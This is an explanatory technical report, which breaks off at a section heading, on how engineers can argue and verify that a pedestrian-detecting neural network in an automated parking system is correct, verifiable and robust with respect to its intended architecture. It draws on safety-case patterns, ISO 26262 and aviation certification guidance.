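# Correctness, Verifiability and Robustness of a Neural Network Architecture as Safety Evidence

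## The claim in the safety argument and the terms it needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If a system contains such a network, its safety case also needs an argument about the network, including its design.

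*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives one form of the claim. In the paper, a self-parking car uses a network to detect pedestrians, and engineers must verify the network's design for "correctness, verifiability, and robustness with respect to the intended model architecture". The paper spends one sentence on this requirement and defines none of the three properties. The evidence an engineer would need to show that the claim is true depends on what an architecture is and where the claim sits in the wider argument.

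### The parking system

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and software drives it to a free space. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes one such system, which was a test case in FOCETA, an EU-funded research project. A planner computes a path to the space and a controller keeps the car on it. The system's neural network is an object detector that turns camera images into a list of objects with their positions and sizes. An emergency brake stops the car when that list contains an obstacle too close ahead.

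Esen and Liao set a single safety goal, which is that the car does not collide with a pedestrian unless the car's velocity is zero. This goal treats stopping as safe, which would not work for an aircraft in flight. It applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. These include one-way lanes that are at least 3 metres wide and free of snow and ice, and a forward speed of at most 2.8 metres per second (about 10 km/h).

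Each component has requirements derived from the goal. Within a certain safety distance, the detector must report pedestrians in the right place, up to a set tolerance, and with a large enough size and the right velocity. The brake must deliver a deceleration of at least 7 metres per second squared if the detector reports a pedestrian within that distance and a collision is near. The published table leaves the distance, the tolerance and the time limit as symbols. At 2.8 metres per second, such braking stops the car in 0.4 seconds and a little over half a metre, so the car needs little room to stop. Much of the safety argument rests on the network because the brake meets its requirement even when the detector misses a pedestrian and the car drives on.

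### Networks, architectures and models

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its input is a list of numbers. A single frame from an HD camera comes to more than six million of them, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out, so engineers usually shrink or crop the image first. The calculation then proceeds in layers, each consisting of many units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, this function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others alone:

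ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of zero computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 from the inputs 3 and 1, and passes on 5. It computes −1 from the inputs 1 and 3, and passes on 0. A layer of such units turns a list x into ReLU(Wx + b), where the table W holds the weights and the list b holds the biases. The next layer takes that result as its input. A "deep" network has many layers.

Training sets the network's weights automatically. In supervised learning, the usual method for detectors, engineers collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), which here are camera images and the correct boxes around the pedestrians. They assume that some unknown function f links each x to its y, and they want the network's function h to come close to f on new images as well as on the collected ones. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that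 measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe training as a heuristic search that starts from an already chosen architecture. They note that the search can get stuck on a mediocre solution and that the finished network may be wrong even on its own training examples. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and running the finished network on new inputs is called inference.

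A network's *architecture* is its layers, operations, connections and sizes, without the values of its weights. The *intended architecture* is the documented design that the built network is supposed to follow, including the reasons for the design choices. The *trained model* is the architecture with the weights that training produced. The *deployed model* is the program that runs in the car, which engineers make by converting, compressing and compiling the trained model for the car's hardware.

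An experiment from the parking project shows how much the weights matter. Esen and Liao built their detector on FCOS3D, a published network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. They trained it further on simulated car-park images with two losses. One was a standard loss that rewards accuracy, and the other was their own safety-oriented loss, built from a ratio of distances and from how much of the true box the predicted box covers. After ten rounds of training, the two versions made a similar number of accurate predictions, but the one trained with the safety-oriented loss made fewer unsafe ones, a difference that inspecting the layers would not have revealed.

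### Goals, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. A goal is a claim, such as "the detector is safe". A strategy is the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones, for instance one for each component. A solution is evidence, such as a test report or a proof, that supports a goal directly. Other boxes record the context in which a goal holds and the assumptions behind it. The engineer starts with one goal at the top and keeps splitting goals until every branch ends in evidence.

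Rueß and Burton contrast safety cases with traditional safety standards, under which a team mostly shows that it followed good practice during development. A safety case has to offer evidence about the system the team built. This matters for a claim about design, because a signed-off design review is evidence about the process. The team needs further evidence to show that the network in the car is the one the reviewers approved.

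Much of the argument recurs from one system to the next, so safety engineers publish patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks to fill in. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous where a pattern does not fit. Their own method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), supplies patterns for six stages of work:

1. fix the scope: the system, the network's role in it, the environment and the hazards;
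2. translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network;
3. justify the data for training and testing;
4. justify how the team trained the model;
5. verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data;
6. show that the requirements still hold after deployment.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, split the deployment stage into two claims. The network must meet its requirements once engineers have integrated it into the system, and must keep meeting them throughout operation. So, on their account, evidence about a trained model does not automatically carry over to the deployed one. The 2025 version covers conventional networks such as image classifiers, but not large language models.

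### From "no collision" down to the design

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, drew the argument for the parking system in a simplified GSN. In paraphrase, and with their numbering, the path to the detector looks like this:

- **G1.** The parking system is safe: no collision with pedestrians unless the car is standing still.
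  - **G2.** The requirements are valid, and engineers have put them into formal language.
  - **G3.** Each component is safe.
    - **G8.** The object detector is safe.
      - **G14.** The data are adequate.
      - **G15.** The model is adequate.
      - **G16.** The verification is adequate.
      - **G17.** Run-time measures catch what the others miss.
    - **G9.** The planner is safe.
    - **G10.** The controller is safe.
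  - **G4.** The system as a whole is safe, according to simulated scenarios and monitoring.

The claim about correctness, verifiability and robustness belongs in the model branch. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, who adopted the argument a year later, divide the detector's part slightly differently, into data, "design and training", and test verification. They state the claim when they discuss design.

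The argument needs a run-time branch because a detector can fail even when its design is executed perfectly. When Esen and Liao put an unfamiliar object such as an animal into the simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise it because the training data contained no animals. A separate monitor compared the detector's output with independent estimates of depth and motion, raised the risk level and made the car stop.

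How does "no collision" turn into a requirement on a network? Rueß and Burton sketch an answer for emergency braking in general. Let S be the set of safe situations. Work backwards through the controller to find every description of the surroundings that would lead it to keep the car inside S. Computer scientists call this set the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S). The perception network then has to satisfy

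perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing just ahead of the parking car. Any object list that makes the brake engage in time is acceptable, even one that puts the pedestrian slightly too far left, but an empty list is not. Rueß and Burton say the idea still needs testing on hard real-world systems. It does show, though, that the top-level requirement is on the network's outputs and doesn't mention layers or units. A claim about architecture therefore supports the safety argument only if a further argument shows that a well-made structure makes the right outputs more likely, or easier to check.

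Sorokin and colleagues do not supply that argument, and they say that a complete assurance case was not their goal. They aimed to automate the bookkeeping with the Evidential Tool Bus, a program that runs an argument as a set of logical rules, calls the tools that produce evidence, and works out which claims need renewal after a change. In the rules, a parent goal holds only if all of its children do. The published rules stop at G8. The four branches under the detector, including the one for the model, appear in the diagram but have no rules.

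Sorokin and colleagues demonstrate only one tool, OpenSBT, which works at the level of the whole system. It searches a simulator for scenarios in which the car fails, and the program records the failing scenarios as the evidence for the corresponding goal. This evidence establishes that somebody ran the search, but it does not establish that the car is safe. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that they did not examine how confident one can be that no further failing tests exist.

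The operating conditions also differ between the papers. Esen and Liao cap the car's speed at about 10 km/h and rule out snow on the driving lanes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list snow among the conditions to be modelled, and under one of the refined rules they extracted from simulation runs, speeds up to 43.79 km/h are within bounds. Both sets of conditions are reasonable for demonstrating a method, but a safety claim has meaning only relative to its context, and the two sets could not both be the context of a single safety case.

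### The pattern behind the claim

Sorokin and colleagues built the detector's branch on earlier patterns, including AMLAS and the one that Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues (2020) published in *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*. Wozniak and colleagues started from the fact that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, did not address machine learning. Their pattern is a template for arguing that a component with machine learning correctly implements the safety requirements assigned to it. They tried it on a pedestrian avoidance system, which closely resembles the parking case. In their pattern, "correct" relates a component to its safety requirements, whereas the 2025 sentence relates a design to an architecture.

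*Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020), by Putzer and Wozniak, who also co-wrote the pattern, explains why design deserves separate attention. It compares choosing a network's layers to software architecture, and training to writing code. The comparison fails on traceability, because a programmer writes each unit of software against explicit requirements and a reviewer can trace one to the other. A network's requirements are implicit in its training data, and no one can attach a requirement to a particular layer in the same way.

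Putzer and Wozniak propose a template process, the "AI Blueprint". The version for supervised learning makes network design a separate phase from data preparation and training, and it lists design verification separately from functional verification. The process takes in requirements and a target level of trustworthiness, and delivers the finished network with an indicator of how much confidence to place in it. Putzer and Wozniak left the detailed specification for later. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) followed with a process model that assigns methods and metrics to the phases of development.

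By 2025, the design claim had a recognised place in the argument, but its wording had become very brief. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network (a graph of linked probabilities) to estimate confidence in three pieces of evidence in the detector's argument. They treat robustness as an uncertainty estimate from dropout, a technique that switches off units at random, and correctness as a matter for test cases, but they do not measure verifiability.

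The phrase "with respect to the intended model architecture" suits correctness, robustness and verifiability to different degrees. It suits correctness if the question is whether the built network has the layers and operations that its design prescribes. If the question is whether the network finds pedestrians, correctness has to be judged against a specification that states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs, and an architecture does not state this. Robustness means that the output stays acceptable when the input changes within stated limits, which depends on the weights as well as the layers. Verifiability is how feasible it is to establish some other property, so an engineer cannot assess it without naming that property, the method and the available computing time. Depending on how the engineer reads these terms, the evidence for the same sentence could be a comparison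 of two files that takes an afternoon or a proof that no current tool can finish.

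## What it means to verify a design against an intended architecture

The claim in the safety argument mentions one thing, the design. An engineer who sets out to check it has three objects to look at: the architecture, the trained model and the deployed model. They need different evidence, and a true statement about one of them can be false or meaningless for another.

An architecture fixes a family of functions, one for each way of filling in the weights:

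H = { h_w : w ∈ W }

Here w is a complete set of weights and biases, and W contains all the sets that the design permits. Training picks one of them, ŵ, and the trained model is the function h_ŵ. The deployed model computes roughly the same function on the car's chip.

A claim belongs to the architecture if it holds for every w in W. Such a claim holds for whatever weights training produces, including when the team retrains the network on new data. If a claim holds only for h_ŵ, the team has to check it again each time the weights change.

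### Sorting claims by the object they concern

Suppose the detector attaches a confidence score to each pedestrian it reports, and the last step in computing the score is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid's output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the score is too, whatever the weights are. An engineer can establish this guarantee by reading the design.

A property that holds for the design in exact arithmetic can still fail in the deployed model. The sigmoid σ(z) is less than 1 for every real z, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds σ(20) to exactly 1, and a later step that divides by 1 − σ(z) would then divide by zero.

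Translation equivariance is a more interesting case. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define an equivariant of a function F as a pair of transformations, g on inputs and g′ on outputs, such that

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)) for every input I.

A transformation g of the input is called an invariant if the corresponding transformation g′ leaves the output unchanged. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in an image, so if the image moves to the right, the layer's output moves with it. This property, called equivariance, holds for any weights, except at the image border and in layers that skip positions. It doesn't guarantee correct detection, because a detector that misses a pedestrian on the left of the image will also miss the same pedestrian on the right.

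A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For a single unit ReLU(wx + b), the smallest such number is |w|. The architecture therefore guarantees a bound before training only if it restricts the weights. For example, keeping every |w| at or below 1 guarantees L = 1 for the unit.

"Detects pedestrians in fog" cannot be a property of a network's architecture. If every weight and bias is set to zero, an ordinary network returns the same output for every image, with or without a pedestrian, even though its layers, operations and connections still match the design. Inspecting the architecture therefore cannot establish that the network tells the two kinds of image apart. The same argument applies to most claims about what a network recognises.

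| Claim about the detector | Object | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence score lies between 0 and 1 | Architecture | The last operation is a sigmoid |
| Moving the image moves the detections | Architecture, with exceptions | Convolutional layers |
| The output changes by at most L times the input change | Architecture if the design restricts the weights, otherwise the trained model | A calculation from the layers or from the weights |
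| The detector reports pedestrians in fog | Trained model | Tests on images of fog |
| The chip processes each image in time | Deployed model | Measurements on the hardware |

Aviation engineers have built the distinction into their development process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project between EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The team first chooses its metrics and the architectures it wants to try. It then trains candidates and compares them on validation data until it has a best one. It evaluates that trained model on separate test data only after this selection is complete. Next, the team converts the model for the aircraft's hardware and verifies the converted program, including its accuracy, running time and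 memory use.

This order of work makes it unclear what "intended" means, because the architecture in the aircraft may come from a search and nobody may have had it in mind when the project began. If the team writes the design document afterwards by copying the search result, the built network matches the intended one by definition and the check is worthless. The team has to freeze the document once the search ends, include its reasons for accepting the chosen architecture, and compare all later versions of the network with it.

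### The property list in ISO 26262

Lists of good properties for a software design are much older than deep learning. In the car industry, the best-known one is in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which deals with software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that "architecture" in the standard means the components of a software system and how they interact, arranged in a hierarchy. This differs from the sense used for networks. In the standard's sense, the parking system's architecture consists of the detector, planner, controller and emergency brake. The network is a single unit in that architecture, and its layers are the unit's internal design.

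The first edition (2011) requires software unit design to follow principles that achieve eight properties: "correctness of data flow and control flow between and within the software units", the right order of execution, consistent interfaces, simplicity, readability, robustness, ease of modification and testability. The second edition (2018) replaces testability with verifiability.

The parking argument's sentence about correctness, verifiability and robustness closely resembles this list. If it comes from there, "correct" originally meant that data reach the right place in the right form. This structural meaning suits a neural network, because its layers and connections describe its data flow.

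Salay and Czarnecki assessed whether each requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition works for machine learning. They assumed that engineers use learning only for individual components and program the rest of the system conventionally. The two obstacles they identified are that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like and that reviewers can't read a trained network the way they read code.

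To measure the damage, they calculated what share of the standard's methods survives each obstacle. For a risk level a, from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest), the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over the verification or testing methods m. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. R(m, a) is 2 for a method that the standard highly recommends at that level and 1 for one that it merely recommends. The averages over the four levels were:

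| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An unreadable implementation thus rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but hardly any of the testing methods. The scores count methods, not the faults each method finds, so 0.97 does not mean that testing a network is nearly as informative as testing a program. A pedestrian detector also tends to have both problems at once, and the table does not cover that combination.

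The standard prescribes principles for achieving the eight design properties, including giving each subprogram one entry and one exit, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion. These are rules for code in languages such as C. Salay and Czarnecki judged them inapplicable to neural networks and found no generally accepted principles to replace them.

They thought the properties themselves were still worth having, and sorted them into those that reduce faults and those that make the implementation easier to interpret. Oddly, they put robustness in the second group. A network can be easy to interpret and still change its output when a few pixels change, so they were clearly not using the word as neural network researchers do.

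Here is how some of the other requirements came out:

| Requirement in the 2011 edition | Result for a network | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the unit's behaviour in full | Impossible for concepts such as "pedestrian" | The strongest partial specification available, plus requirements on the data |
| Describe the design in a suitable notation | Works; diagrams of layers already serve | None, though the notations lack a standard |
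| Verify the unit against its design and safety requirements | Works in part; walk-throughs and inspections need a readable model | Research on interpretability |
| Show by tests that the unit has the specified functionality | Works, but every failed test needs careful assessment | An analysis of why each test passed or failed |
| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | Does not work directly | Comparable measures for networks |

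The last row remains a problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

Salay and Czarnecki's assessment ruled out back-to-back tests, in which engineers run a design model and the code made from it on the same inputs and compare the results. That verdict looks wrong in hindsight too, because a trained model and its deployed version correspond to the design model and its code.

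They proposed twelve new requirements and amended three existing ones. The first new requirement says that if engineers can completely specify a safety requirement, they must implement it by conventional programming. This rule covers "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which distance sensors and signal processing can handle, but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Conventional programming is a serious option for the parking car, since an emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle would not need to recognise pedestrians.

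Two of the new requirements concern the choice of architecture. The team must choose the most interpretable type of model that is expressive enough for the task, and must justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. If several types qualify, the team must choose one that has part of the specification built in, as convolutional networks do with translation. These requirements come closer than anything in the original standard to testing whether a network's design is good. But they are rather loose, because a team usually finds out whether a model is expressive enough by training it, and interpretability has no agreed scale.

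The earlier analysis by Salay and colleagues suggests why patching the standard might not be enough. About 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for software units did not apply to machine learning at all. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the intent behind each technique, such as making the implementation clear to a reviewer, and let teams choose how to achieve it.

### How little research there was on correct or verifiable designs

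For *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) retrieved 950 papers from six digital libraries and selected 83, published between 2011 and 2018. They sorted these by the properties that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires at each stage of development. ISO 26262 adapts that standard for cars.

| Property of the architecture design | Papers |
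|---|---|
| Simplicity and understandability | 31 |
| Freedom from intrinsic design faults | 10 |
| Fault tolerance | 5 |
| Verifiable and testable design | 2 |
| Correctness with respect to the safety requirements | 1 |
| Completeness with respect to the safety requirements | 0 |
| Defence against common-cause failure | 0 |

Three of the 83 papers dealt with a correct or verifiable design, and that count is generous. The only paper under correctness used a deep network to compress the decision tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and showed that the compressed version kept the required safety performance. This result applies to a trained model, and retraining the same architecture could have produced one that didn't meet the requirement.

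One of the two papers on verifiable design concerns architecture. In it, Ehlers argued that networks are easier to verify if their units use piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Zhang and Li found no standard procedure for deciding which types of network are easier to verify.

The ten papers on intrinsic faults are mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. Zhang and Li warn that a design that resists these can still have faults, because other disturbances, such as a noisier signal, can also cause errors.

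Their search covers control software in safety-critical systems and ends in 2018, so we can infer little from it about verification research in general or about later work. It does show that when engineers began writing safety arguments for networks, almost no literature supported the claim "the architecture is correct".

### What the current rules require

For cars, the main addition since then is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full international standard. This one supplements ISO 26262 for systems that contain AI and covers safety requirements, data, verification and the assurance argument.

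Aviation has more detailed guidance, though most of it is still in draft. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or team with them, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must also offer "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

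Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, summarise the objectives for the learning process as follows:

- **LM-02 and LM-05:** define suitable performance metrics and validate the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions.
- **LM-03:** identify the hardware and software used for training, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them.
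- **LM-04:** provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", that is, numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs.
- **LM-06:** document every transformation between training and the aircraft, and show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour.

On their account, robustness covers both small input disturbances, such as noise, and behaviour in adverse or unusual situations. Architecture comes up mainly under explainability, where an applicant may choose a more interpretable design. The team must also keep records that link the delivered model to a known dataset and training set-up. If the target hardware changes, the team must determine which objectives to reassess.

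All five objectives concern the trained model, the deployed model or the process that made them, so an applicant who had verified only an architecture would meet none of them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use.

The newest version, Proposed Issue 03, came out on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) extended it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August. EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, names Issue 02 as the basis.

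Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing it together. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

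Its first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to design assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA likewise accepts no machine learning at levels A and B for now.

The presentation describes a network's "low level design" as something that the machine develops and that engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs. In this sense the design includes the weights, so "We verified the design" would cover the trained model, and reviewing the layers would be only the first step. A team that adopts the parking wording has to state whether "design" includes the weights.

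The United States has worked through a complete, small-scale case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a compact network from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of them. The network suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot makes the decision. The function is at level D. Collins gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an overview of the architecture, operating conditions, data and training, along with test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance. The architecture was part of the evidence, but the performance claim had to be based on the trained model's results.

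### Is "verifying an architecture" a category mistake?

A more basic objection to the claim is that it may make no sense to call an architecture correct or robust, because only a trained model behaves in any particular way. Salay and colleagues come close to this view. They write that a deep network does have an architecture in the sense of layers and connections, but that training implements the required function and the architecture is more like a generic execution layer. The same layers can learn to find pedestrians or to read road signs.

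They made the point about end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands without the usual separate components. The parking system still has those components, but the remark about layers also applies to its detector. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) similarly wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

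This argument seems right against behavioural claims, and the all-zero network makes the same point, but it goes too far as an argument against any verification of architectures. If an architecture is like an execution layer, it is also like a programming language. Showing that a language is well designed does not show that any program in it is correct, but safety engineers still care about the language. The ISO 26262 requirements that Salay and Czarnecki examined include criteria for choosing one, including an unambiguous definition, and guidelines on topics such as strong typing and restricted subsets. A good choice rules out whole classes of error in every program written in the language. A sigmoid at the output also rules out some errors for every set of weights, though on a smaller scale.

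Retraining is another reason to want evidence about the architecture. Salay and colleagues point out that a slightly different training set can produce a model with a very different internal structure, even if the two models behave alike, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Any property the team has shown to hold for all possible weights still holds after retraining.

The weaker part of the reply is the idea that design choices count as evidence because someone can review them. A reviewer needs criteria to review them against. For code, these can come from decades of experience with what goes wrong, but Salay and Czarnecki found no accepted design principles for networks in 2018, and the literature search a year later found almost nothing. "We chose this architecture because it scored best on the validation data" is an honest and probably common reason, but it is a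 fact about some trained models. A review adds something if the reason concerns the architecture itself, for example that the output function excludes negative distances or that the team's verifier can handle this type of unit.

The parking claim can still be made if it is split into separate claims about the architecture, the trained model and the deployed model. The claim about the architecture can be that named properties hold for all permitted weights and that its operations suit a named verification method. The claim about the trained model must be that the detector reports pedestrians within the safety distance, at a stated error rate and under stated disturbances. For the deployed model, the evidence must show that the program in the car has the documented structure and keeps the tested behaviour.

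## Whether the built network matches its design

An engineer can check design conformity, the structural sense of "correct", without any images of pedestrians. Conformity matters because a proof or test result about one network is of little use if the car runs a different one.

### What a checkable design contains

A drawing of three boxes marked "convolution", "normalisation" and "ReLU" leaves so much open that two teams could build different networks from it. Suppose these operations form the first block of the parking detector. The convolution turns the image's three colour channels into 16 new channels, using a 3×3 window of weights for each pair of input and output channels. The normalisation then rescales every number z in a channel to

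n(z) = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation that the network stored during training, and γ and β are learned weights. A checkable description might have these entries (a tensor is an array of numbers):

| Item | Entry for the first block |
|---|---|
| Operator graph | Image → convolution → normalisation → ReLU → second block |
| Tensor shapes | Input 3 × 384 × 640, output 16 × 384 × 640 |
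| Operator semantics | The window moves one pixel at a time; zeros fill the border; normalisation uses the stored μ and σ |
| Preprocessing | Channels in the order red, green, blue; pixel values divided by 255 |
| Number formats | 32-bit floating point in training, 8-bit integers in the car |
| Reasons | ReLU comes last so that the block never passes on a negative number |

Preprocessing is easy to forget because it happens outside the network. If the camera software sends the blue channel first but the detector expects red first, the detector receives every image in the wrong colours even though all its layers match the design.

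How exact the operator semantics must be is a harder question. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of description:

1. **Mathematics.** Each operation is a formula over real numbers.
2. **Number format.** The description adds the format and what happens outside its range. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the description must define the result of 127 + 1.
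3. **Order of operations.** In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) is 0.
4. **Execution.** The description assigns the operations to the hardware's registers and arithmetic units and fixes the rounding.

Two programs that match at the fourth level give bit-for-bit identical outputs. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, consider this level very costly to reach, partly because training frameworks change often. They propose instead to accept a small difference and show that it does no harm.

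### Checking one block

Shape and type checks are quick, so they come first. The convolution must receive three channels and the second block must accept 16. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021) turns such conditions into rules for a checking program. For example, a layer made for four-dimensional tensors must receive one, and reshaping must not change the number of elements. *TorchLean* (2026) makes shape part of a tensor's definition in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anyone who adds an operator must supply its mathematical meaning and a rule for its input and output shapes.

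Counting parameters is just as quick. The convolution has one weight for each combination of window position, input channel and output channel, plus one bias for each output channel:

3 · 3 · 3 · 16 + 16 = 448

The normalisation adds 16 values of γ and 16 of β, bringing the total to 480 parameters. Checking the parameter count exposes a wrong window size or a missing bias, since a 5×5 convolution would have 1,216 parameters and a 3×3 convolution without bias would have 432.

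Now suppose a programmer has swapped the normalisation and the ReLU. Neither operation alters the shape of its input, and the ReLU has no parameters, so every shape and count stays the same. The function does change. In a channel with μ = 2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the results are:

| Output of the convolution | Block as designed | Swapped block |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

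The swapped block passes on negative numbers, which the design was meant to prevent.

Comparing the operator graphs catches the swap, because the arrow between the two operations is reversed. Doran and Veljanovska, in *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI*, want to automate this comparison. In their workflow, the team writes the design as a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for moving networks between tools, and trains the network from that file. An "Architecture Validator" then checks that the trained network's file has the same architecture. They were still designing the prototype when they wrote the paper.

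"The same architecture" needs a definition that allows for the legitimate ways tools rewrite graphs. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare et al., 2023) shows how one PyTorch operation, which finds the maximum of each row, becomes two operations in ONNX. A compiler may also merge the normalisation into the convolution by replacing each weight w with γw/σ and each bias b with γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The merged block computes the same function in exact arithmetic with 448 parameters instead of 480. A useful comparison therefore needs a list of permitted rewrites and a justification for each. This merge is valid for the block as designed but not for the swapped one, where the ReLU comes between the convolution and the normalisation.

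For a layer-by-layer comparison, an engineer writes a second implementation from the design document and loads the same weights into both programs. The engineer then runs both on the same inputs and looks for the first layer whose outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. This can catch the swap too, but only if some input produces a value like −1 or 1 in the table above. Testing a freshly initialised network usually won't reveal the swap, because a new normalisation layer usually starts with μ = 0, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, and the order makes no difference with those values.

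The reference has to come from the design. If the training code already contains the swap, the trained and deployed models both have it, so comparing them won't reveal it. The detector may still work quite well, because training fits the weights to whatever order the code has.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports a real fault of this sort in timm, a widely used library of vision models. Its GCViT classifier divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. With two images of two windows each, the summaries should come in the order 1, 1, 2, 2. The code produced 1, 2, 1, 2, so some windows received the summary of the wrong image. All shapes and counts were right, but an image's scores changed by up to 0.01 depending on which other images the network processed with it. The average magnitude of the scores was 0.21. Replacing one function call reduced the difference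 to 0.0000003.

Gwardys found the fault without a design document, by replacing one image in a batch and checking whether the results for the others changed. A team that used timm as its reference implementation would have copied the fault. The mix-up could not occur in a car that processes one image at a time, so the car's results would differ from those the team got when testing in batches.

### Tracing the design back to its reasons

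Conventional code is traceable because engineers first break its requirements down into detail. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, they continue until a programmer can write the code from the requirements without further information. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) argues that this is generally impossible for a task that needs a neural network, because if engineers could break down "recognise a pedestrian" that far, they could program the task without a neural network.

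Aravantinos and Diehl replace the detailed requirements with the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration (including the loss and the random seeds), which together determine the trained network. They replace the source code with the architecture and the weights. They say that tracing individual weights to individual training images would be possible but useless, because nobody can interpret what one unit does.

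Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers arrive at an architecture by trial and error, so the record links every version to its predecessor and to its score on one agreed metric. For example, an entry for the first block might record that a 3×3 window replaced a 5×5 window in version 7 and the score rose. A reviewer can check this entry, but it only shows that version 7 scored higher than version 6. Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last attempt as if it were the first.

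A reason about the structure itself, such as the reason for putting ReLU last, is easier to confirm because the graph comparison shows whether the built network has that structure.

### Structural faults in real programs

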